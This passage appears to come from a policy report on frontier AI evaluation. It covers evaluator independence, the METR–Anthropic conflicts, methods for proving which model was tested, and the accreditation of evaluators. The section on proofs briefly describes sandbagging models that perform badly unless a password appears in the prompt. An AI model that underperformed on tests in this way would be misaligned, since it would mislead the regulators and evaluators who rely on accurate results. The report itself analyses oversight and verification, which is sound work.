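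6. *Analytic autonomy.* The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
7. *Transparency.* The evaluator explains its methods, so that readers can judge the result.

The first two conditions concern the evaluator's relationship to the developer, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds both full of loopholes. The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company "simultaneously". A member of the METR team that assessed AI research at Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the checklist answer was still, correctly, "No". Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the earlier job was not on the checklist. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

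AEF-1 also does not forbid a developer's competitor from owning a stake in the evaluator, or even controlling it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Under the stricter rule that American heart specialists follow when writing treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators.

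The gap in the employment question is easy to fix by asking about the past four years and any job talks. But Bak-Coleman's source for the Anthropic talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR did tell readers what the checklist did not cover. None of the cases shows that a tie changed a finding, so Bak-Coleman's description of the evaluations as "clearly captured" is too strong. The future-access problem is harder to fix because a form the evaluator fills in cannot bind the developer.

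Another weakness of AEF-1, common to most industry standards, is that its future users helped write it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists METR staff among the contributors. Separately, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that evaluators need under the Code of Practice, and the AI Office has since published a report on the workshop.

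### Designing the test and running it

AEF-1 applies to an evaluator who already has access. Adan and colleagues study how evaluators get access and who can take it away. They distinguish design authority (deciding what to test, how to score it and how to analyse the results) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computers, data, funding and model access). They applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers coded each project from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

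| Design | Infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | A multilingual joint test by government institutes; two medical studies led from the US and Spain | None in the joint test; not assessed in the studies |
| Shared | External | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Minimal |
| African-led | External | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, three language benchmarks | Partial |
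| African-led | Partly African-led | Lelapa AI's tests of its own language model | Partial |
| African-led | African-led | Sunbird AI's speech recognition tests; SAfriSenti, on sentiment in South African languages | High |
| African-led | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in Rwandan universities | Only for the written analysis |

Designing its own tests makes an evaluator only partly independent. Uhura, for example, introduced its own benchmark but tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' APIs, with free credits from OpenAI. Nothing guaranteed that the researchers could repeat the test on the next model.

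Money was not always the obstacle. The SAfriSenti team was highly independent with no outside funding, using university hardware, some rented computing power and volunteers. The Spanish-led study, which used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, ran on a single consumer graphics card. The hospitals could probably have afforded the card, but they had neither the expertise nor the authority to run the study.

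Adan and colleagues admit that their main result is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical analysis. The researchers therefore coded the roles of ten government bodies in three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, held between November 2024 and July 2025. In every test, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya labelled Swahili answers in one test and wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing in the next, but a lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools.

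Canada also has no record of running a model in any of the three tests, so national income cannot be the only explanation. The records do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. This division of work had a practical drawback in the test of AI agents, where automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the errors in Swahili but did not control the scoring.

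Adan and colleagues have not yet applied their framework to evaluators in rich countries, but their coding rules give an idea of the result. They count a grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will, but they count free credits from a company as only partly the evaluator's own. By that rule, METR would resemble Lelapa AI, which designed its own tests but ran them on free credits from Microsoft.

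### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges made the case against METR in September 2026, a month before METR's team started work inside Anthropic. Much of the case concerns METR's relationships with employees of AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to these employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same standard would probably require METR to do so.

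METR's funding is also indirectly linked to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, supported the nonprofit from which METR later separated. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

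METR disputes little of this and disclosed much of it. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to report any conflict it cannot remove. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". That statement dates from its early pilots, and METR's role has grown since.

METR's record is the best evidence that it does not only want to please Anthropic. In March, one of its staff found previously unknown faults in Anthropic's monitoring. In its review of the company's models from mid-July, METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. While Anthropic was preparing changes to its February Risk Report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another if the final text affected its opinions.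 Other evaluators also have drawbacks, because a firm with no friends at Anthropic may know too little about frontier models, and one with enough staff may want Anthropic's business.

This reply answers the charge of bias better than the charge of powerlessness. A friendly evaluator can still find and publish faults, as METR has done, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. METR could address the question of bias more easily by accepting another of Gyges' suggestions and hiring an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

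### Remedies

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. After an accident, a company could show a court a favourable report from a friendly evaluator. Each of the usual remedies strengthens only some aspects of independence.

**Pooled or state funding** keeps an evaluator from depending on a single developer for money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. All the money would still come from the companies, and the Forum is their own association, so someone else should decide who gets the grants. State funding avoids this problem but depends on budgets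 and politics. Either kind of funding should last several years. All twelve African projects relied on resources with an end date, and Adan and colleagues consider project funding poorly suited to monitoring models as they change.

Having an outside body assign evaluators would probably help more than changing the funding alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that companies now either test their own models or select the vendor. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle funding, accreditation and independence. If such a body chose the evaluator, a developer could pay the full fee without giving the evaluator a reason to be lenient, because a strict evaluator would be as likely to get the next assignment as a lenient one. The developer would need a right to object, but only on security grounds and with reasons, since otherwise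 it could veto every strict candidate.

Cooling-off periods address evaluation staff's ties to AI companies. A long ban would exclude many qualified people from an already small field, since many who understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier company. A reasonable compromise might be to require evaluators to disclose any tie from the past four years, bar them from evaluating a company they left within the past year, and remove them from an evaluation as soon as they begin job talks with the company being evaluated.

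Using several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to influence the result, provided that they don't share the same reasons to go easy on it. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of going easy on a developer. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all three do so is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they share a funder or a circle of friends and go easy for the same reason, the chance can be as high as 30%. Three organisations from the same community may therefore provide much less protection than three unrelated ones. Publishing their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks, would at least show readers where they differ.

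**Legal protection** matters most to researchers who have no agreement with the developer. Someone who tests a public model for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of use, and can lose their account or face a lawsuit. A "safe harbour" is a promise, in law or in a company's policy, not to punish such testing if the researcher acts in good faith. Many speakers supported the idea at an October 2024 workshop co-organised by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Software security already had legal protections, reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws, while AI researchers often did not know whom to tell. A safe harbour does not give researchers access to unreleased models or to model internals, but it protects testers whom no developer has chosen or paid, and who do not depend on a developer for future invitations.

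## How to prove which model was tested and how

In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models. The launch post, quoted by Willison (2025), credited the score to "an experimental chat version". It had reached second place, but *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that Meta had optimised it for conversation and that users had access to a different version. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which show longer, more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena also announced new rules for entries and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison. The released version then ranked 32nd, according to a social media post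 in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Nobody had faked a vote. The score was accurate for one model, and readers took it to describe another. An official who hears that a model captured 14 of 100 flags could be misled in the same way, because that sentence combines four claims:

1. The developer's new model took the test, not some other model.
2. The test was the agreed one, with all 100 exercises and the agreed settings.
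3. The model captured 14 flags.
4. Customers are using the same model that took the test.

An independent evaluator can still be wrong about which model it tested and how. It usually reaches the model through a connection that the developer controls, and it cannot directly see what system is responding.

### Running the test again

The simplest check is for a second evaluator to repeat the test. This needs no new technology, but it costs about as much as the original. Under the sample contract, repeating the test could take 500 runs of up to a million tokens each.

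The two scores will rarely match exactly. If the model has a 15% chance of capturing each flag, two honestly reported runs through the 100 exercises can easily differ by as many as 10 flags. A rerun would therefore expose a developer that reported 14 flags when the true figure was 40, but not one that underreported the score by five.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when the randomness in its choice of words is turned off. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different replies. They differed because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from the left, but 1,010 when it adds the two fours first. A busy server changes the order of its sums depending on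 how it groups requests, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Software can keep the order the same, but an early version reduced the server's output by about 20%.

Rerunning the test is much less useful for identifying the model, because a dishonest developer could give both evaluators the same weakened version and their results would match. An evaluator who has the weights can avoid this by running the model on its own computers. The evaluator can also check, word by word, whether the replies in the original record differ from the model's predictions by more than rounding would explain.

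### Signed records and commitments

A digital signature lets people detect changes made to a run record after the test. The evaluator signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes a single character, the check fails. Signing takes almost no effort, but it only shows who signed the record and that it has not changed since, so a signed record can still be false.

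To prevent substitutions before and during the test, the parties can use a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties someone to a piece of data without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. A commitment has two properties:

- It is *binding*, because nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint.
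- It is *hiding*, because nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint. Data that is easy to guess needs extra protection. If a developer published the hash of "14", anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and find the match, so the developer has to add a long random number before hashing.

Under the example rule, the developer would publish a commitment to its weights before the test, and the evaluator would publish one for the exercises. If either were later accused of switching files, it could show the original to a court or regulator, which would recompute the fingerprint.

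Commitments also make spot checks effective. Suppose a model captured 25 flags in 100 exercises, but the developer wants to report only 14. The developer has to falsify the records of 11 exercises. If it must commit to all 100 records before the regulator picks 20 at random for close examination, there is about a 93% chance that the regulator will pick at least one of the falsified records.

But a commitment to the weights only identifies a file, and the developer's servers might be running a different one. The fingerprint also changes completely if the developer compresses the weights to make the model cheaper to run, although the model may behave almost the same. Someone therefore has to link the fingerprint to the model that is answering queries.

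### Comparing replies statistically

A customer without access to the weights can look for signs in the replies that a different model has been substituted. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of the model and to the suspect service, then measures how much the two sets of replies differ. The tester then calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If that probability is below 5%, the tester rejects the hypothesis that both sets came from the same model.

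Collecting more replies makes it easier to detect a substituted model. Suppose the promised model answers a question with "yes" 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 50% of the time. With 100 replies from each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could be luck. With 1,000 replies from each, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and a 10-point gap is unlikely to be luck.

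*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed significantly from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. A separate technique, which identifies a model by the style of its replies, gave broadly similar results. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the result covers only the replies in the sample. With a 5% threshold, about one honest service in 20 will fail.

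The method needs trusted replies to compare against. For a closed model, only the developer can supply them, so the method can catch a reseller more easily than it can catch the developer. An evaluator could partly solve this problem by saving replies from its pre-release tests and comparing them with replies from the public service. A difference would be a good reason to ask questions but would not prove that the developer had switched models, since new safeguards or standing instructions also change how a model answers.

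### Secure chips

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the computer's owner cannot read or change what runs there. In hardware attestation, the chip uses a secret key that nobody can extract to sign a statement about the program and data inside the enclave.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined these features into a way of testing a model when the developer and the evaluator do not trust each other. Applied to the example rule, it would work like this:

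1. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the test program and the 100 exercises.
2. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the software.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the statement. The developer then encrypts its weights, and the evaluator its exercises, so that only the enclave can open them.
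4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test.
5. The enclave adds the statement to a public log.
6. After release, the developer serves customers from an enclave too. It checks the weights against the log before it starts and attaches a signed statement to every reply.

This covers all four claims, but only if the developer takes the last step, which means moving its whole public service into enclaves.

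The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on an ordinary processor in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics chip (GPU) outside an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave only roughly doubled the cost. At 1.84 tokens a second, one machine would take more than eight years to process the 500 million tokens that the sample contract allows.

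Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of exam questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version, though a shorter context also contributed to the gap. A developer could use compression to get a valid attestation of a low score. If the compression is done inside an enclave, the protocol can show that the compressed model came from the original, but it cannot show that the two are equally good at hacking. Rules should therefore require testing the version that customers get.

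Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which should remove most of the overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead of a finished system to be as low as fivefold, but noted in 2025 that these enclaves could not yet spread a model over several GPUs. Frontier models usually need many GPUs. In hacking exercises, the computer that the model attacks would also have to run in an enclave, or the regulator would have to trust whoever runs it.

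Everyone involved has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on chips from several makers makes the score harder to fake, since a regulator can choose which signature to trust. But it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the weights or the exercises.

Anthropic has described a design for protecting data while its models run, in which a "keyserver" determines which environments are trusted. If the developer runs that server, outsiders still rely on the developer. Anthropic says it is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run independent keyservers.

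### The enclave pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has organised two trials. In 2024 it worked with Anthropic and the UK's institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how a researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code before an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a GPU common in data centres, ran it on the actual model and data. For this trial, those were harmless substitutes, GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a public biology dataset.

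The whole process took 28 minutes, including just over one minute for the transfer and computing. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the enclave, so for a small test, getting agreement may add more time than the cryptography. A real hacking test would have much more code to review.

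The second trial used confidential material. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested one of Google's Gemini models without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts or replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

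This solves the problem that a developer can learn a test's contents by watching it run. It is less useful for showing customers which model they are getting, because the pilot did not show that the public service ran the same model as the enclave. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models. The enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, which makes an independent check of the attestation especially important.

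### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply while keeping the weights secret. The checker has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the developer or a chip maker.

It may seem strange that anyone could check a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

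A(Br) = Cr.

If C is wrong, the check will almost certainly fail, as long as the checker draws r from a large range. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million. In this simple version, the checker has to see all three matrices. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks, in which the checker sees only commitments to the secret numbers.

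For the example rule, a proof could work as follows. Before the test, the developer publishes a commitment C to its weights W. The evaluator sends the first prompt, x, and the developer returns the model's reply, y, with a proof of the statement

"I know weights W that match C, and the model with weights W turns x into y."

The evaluator checks the proof, runs the model's command in its own sandbox and sends back the output in the next prompt. This repeats until the model submits a flag or runs out of attempts. At the end, the evaluator has a record of every reply with its proof and counts 14 flags. After release, a customer can ask for a proof of any reply and check it against the same C.

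The proofs show which model replied, but not whether the evaluator ran the agreed test. To confirm that, a regulator needs the exercises and the sandbox records. The developer also sees the exercises, because it does the computing, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next test. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the developer could generate 50 replies to the same prompt and submit the least capable. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to fix the random numbers in advance.

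A proof could also cover the score, so that the replies stay private. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes this option and the alternative of publishing a proof for each reply. Publishing the replies lets outsiders calculate other things from them, such as whether a face-recognition model works worse for some groups, but it also lets competitors train a copy on them. Proving only the final score prevents both. Proving the score is much harder for coding tests and hacking exercises, because the proof also has to cover the running of the code.

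### What the proofs cost

South and colleagues used zkSNARKs, a kind of proof that is short and quick to check but was very slow to produce in 2024. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to produce and under three seconds to check. A model needs a separate proof for every token it writes. The developer also needed a 219-gigabyte file, called a "proving key", to make the proofs. South and colleagues wrote that such limits ruled out frontier models for the time being.

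In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a system developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model from the leaderboard dispute. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that gives a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

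| Proof | Parameters in the model | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds |
| Preprint cited by noze | 8 billion | 150 seconds |
| Earlier proof for Maverick | 400 billion | 51 seconds |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | 0.009 seconds |

The hardware differed, so the table gives only a rough idea of the progress. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes much of FlashProve's speed to three design choices. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the proof covers only those. The system proves requests in batches after the model has replied. It also feeds the weights to the GPU in pieces, so one H100 is enough.

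The developer first takes about 39 minutes to compute a commitment to the weights, which covers about 16 million requests. Each request of 1,024 tokens then gets a proof of about 19 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can check in 17 seconds. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead is about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, or 94 times compared with a server at the heaviest load tested. If the GPU time for a hacking test cost $10,000, proving every reply would cost roughly $700,000 to $950,000.

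The model can answer at once and the developer can supply the proof later, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". They also suggest a separate method to reduce the cost, in which customers challenge the developer to prove only some replies. A regulator could likewise challenge a random sample of replies. If a company used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, 100 random challenges would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. At 1% of replies, the chance would be only 63%.

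Token limits are an obstacle as well as price. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, while an agent working on a hacking exercise may have to reread hundreds of thousands. In August, the start-up Attestable announced a prover with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which would still cover only the beginning of a long exercise. The company labels its results "alpha", according to noze.

Software mistakes are another risk. Anthropic used Claude to help build FlashProve, and the team wrote computer-checked proofs that the design is sound. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the design in those proofs and the working code all match, so a person has to compare them. The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has not been formally checked in this way. A bug in it should not let a false proof past a correct checker, but it could leak information about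 the weights.

### What is ready to use

| Method | Which model took the test? | What were the test and score? | Is the same model in use? | Whom the regulator has to trust | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Only if the evaluator has the weights | Yes, within the range of chance | Only if the rerun uses the public service | Second evaluator, and usually the developer | In use |
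| Signed records | No | Yes, if the signer is honest | No | Signer | Ready; the technology is routine |
| Statistical comparison | Partly | No | Partly | Supplier of the trusted replies | In use by researchers |
| Secure chips | Yes | Yes | Only if the public service also uses them | Chip maker | Pilots |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Only with further proofs or an honest evaluator | Yes, for the replies proved | Authors of the checking software | Prototypes |

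*Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that no laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve. Secure chips are closer to practical use, and CAISI is collaborating with OpenMined to run evaluations using OpenMined's software.

A regulator that wanted to apply the example rule now would do better to combine less demanding methods. It could require a commitment to the weights before the test, signed records of every run, and a second evaluator to repeat 20 exercises chosen at random. To check that the public service runs the committed weights, an evaluator working inside the company could compute the fingerprint of the weights on a few of the company's servers, without warning. The developer might still deceive the evaluator, since this check relies on a person rather than a proof, but it would have exposed a mismatch like Maverick's.

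### What a proof leaves out

South and colleagues write that a proof of a test result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An enclave will sign a score of 14 whether the exercises were realistic or trivial, and whether the evaluator spent a month on elicitation or used the first prompt they thought of. The signed statement can help a little because it ties the score to a specific test program and settings, which a regulator can then examine.

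A proof also cannot show that a model will behave the same way outside the test. The sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues studied did badly unless the prompt contained a password. Their weights were the same with and without the password, so a correct proof that the released model matched the tested one would not have revealed the sandbagging.

A company also runs other software around its models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a policy that Anthropic published with Claude Fable in June 2026, under which the model's behaviour would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. A proof about the weights does not cover the classifier's decisions. To find out what customers get, a regulator would also need commitments to the safeguards and standing instructions.

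The hardest thing to prove is that a developer has no other, untested model. It could have one model tested, prove that every reply to customers came from that model, and still use a more dangerous one internally. Anthropic suggests that regulators might use provable inference to check that a company's chips run only approved models. Regulators would then need a complete list of the chips and an account of everything each one does, because a chip that spends 90% of its time on approved work could spend the other 10% on something else. Without such an account, evaluators have to look for a second model in the company's computing records and ask staff whether one exists.

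## Who accredits the evaluators

A signed record can show that an evaluator ran the agreed test on the right model, but not that the evaluator was competent. An official who receives a score of 14 flags out of 100 usually can't judge that either. In other industries, specialist bodies check the evaluators.

### The chain of trust

Suppose a company wants to sell a painted toy abroad. A standard sets how much lead the paint may contain and how to measure it, and a laboratory takes the measurement. An accreditation body visits the laboratory to examine its staff, equipment and records, and may send it a sample whose lead content the body already knows. A government recognises the accreditation body, as Britain does with the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). If other countries recognise that body too, the company does not have to repeat the test at every border.

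Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) links accreditation bodies internationally. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, it took over the roles of two older organisations, one for laboratories and one for certifiers, on 1 January 2026. It runs an arrangement under which countries recognise accredited tests, inspections and certificates from elsewhere (Global ACI, 2026). The accreditation bodies examine one another and have no higher authority to accredit them, but governments can stop accepting their decisions.

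Frontier AI has evaluators, but the testing guides from NIST and the international network are voluntary, and there seems to be no accreditation programme designed for frontier evaluators.

### Four standards an evaluator might use

ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories. It applies to any organisation that does laboratory work, however few people it employs (ISO/IEC, 2017), so a small evaluator could qualify. Accreditation covers a list of named tests, not everything a laboratory does. An evaluator could probably seek it for running 100 fixed exercises in a named release of Inspect and counting the flags. Testing software doesn't rule out accreditation, since NIST already runs a programme that accredits laboratories for security testing. But the evaluator would also have to show that its method suits its purpose, which is feasible if the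 purpose is to count flags under fixed settings and much harder if it is to find the most a model can do.

**ISO/IEC 17020** covers inspection, which ISO/IEC (2026) define as examining an item and determining whether it conforms to requirements. The item can be a product, process or service, and the requirements can come from a regulation, a contract or a company's internal specifications. The example rule, the sample contract clause and a developer's own safety framework would therefore all qualify. The standard is probably the best fit for the yearly audits in Illinois and for evaluators who work inside a developer. The American defence department already uses it in its cybersecurity scheme for contractors. The firms that assess those contractors must meet the standard to be accredited, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026).

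**ISO/IEC 17065** is for bodies that certify products, processes or services. BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* describes this certification as assurance that a product complies with the requirements in a standard or similar document. A certifier could use the example rule as its requirement, but the certificate would mean only that the model had met that rule. No accepted standard sets out what makes a frontier model safe enough to release. The revised edition of 17065, which was at the final-draft stage in 2026, will not fill that gap because it is a standard for certifiers, not for models.

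**ISO/IEC 42006** is the only one of the four written for AI. ISO/IEC (2025) designed it for bodies that audit AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. Accreditation has advanced furthest under this standard. Around September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certifiers, including BSI and Schellman, had almost completed a pilot, and that twelve more had applications in progress. But these certifiers do not measure what a model can do, so a developer could have an excellent management system and a model that solves 90 of the 100 exercises.

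A frontier evaluator could plausibly be accredited today for a narrow test under ISO/IEC 17025, or for compliance checks under ISO/IEC 17020. It would first have to find an accreditation body whose assessors understood the work. An official could not tell from either accreditation whether the evaluator is good at finding dangerous capabilities.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Even a competent evaluator may have had too little time or access to support a strong conclusion. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which should show readers how far they can rely on a particular audit.

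| Level | What it demands | Who may do it | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with several model versions and some staff interviews | One organisation or a small team | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; repeating some of the company's own tests, reading its decision records and checking that customers get the audited model | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | "The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rule" |
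| AAL-3, high | Several years, with authority to examine anything and a full account of computing use | Several accredited auditors whom the company does not pay | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and physical tests of sample chips | Independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | "The company kept to the limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" |

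The levels address what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about what was examined. For example, the auditor may test the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one in internal use, or the company may give a model new tools after the audit. Two components may be safe separately but dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored weights badly.

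Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The top level draws on arms control and might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

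The levels are difficult to use now because, from AAL-2 upwards, they call for accredited auditors, and no accreditation system exists yet. Each level also combines time, access and independence, which do not always go together. METR's team at Anthropic, for instance, has the continuing presence of AAL-3, but Anthropic decides what the team may see and can redact its reports. A reader would learn more from separate grades for time, access and independence.

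### An overseer modelled on financial audit

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The PCAOB sets standards for the firms that audit American public companies, inspects their work and can punish them.

The AI version would also be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than a government agency and change its standards faster. A government would still have final approval of those standards. The nonprofit could accredit auditors, fine them or withdraw their credentials. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. Several governments might appoint its board, which would need many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

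A separate accreditation programme would start with basic training in AI, audit methods and ethics, then add specialties such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation by having qualified staff and quality controls. People without credentials could still take on limited technical roles, which would help because the field has few experts.

As of December 2026 this remains a proposal. Brundage and colleagues expect the necessary laws to take time, and suggest that companies, donors and insurers meanwhile pay for public reports on audit quality. One useful measure would be how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators that the overseer would inspect. They know the work well, but they have an interest in rules that suit their organisations.

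### California's private verifiers

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". The text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish the criteria and application rules by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose their own benchmarks and methods. They may charge a market rate to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing a verifier for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

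No developer has to hire one of these verifiers, but the original bill offered a strong incentive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it as giving developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. Removing the legal protection was sensible, because developers would have looked for the most lenient verifier and victims would have borne the losses. But it also leaves developers with little reason to use the scheme.

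The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, an evaluator who only ran the 100 exercises would not have to register. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also banned them from working for the company for 12 months before and after an audit, but legislators dropped those bans.

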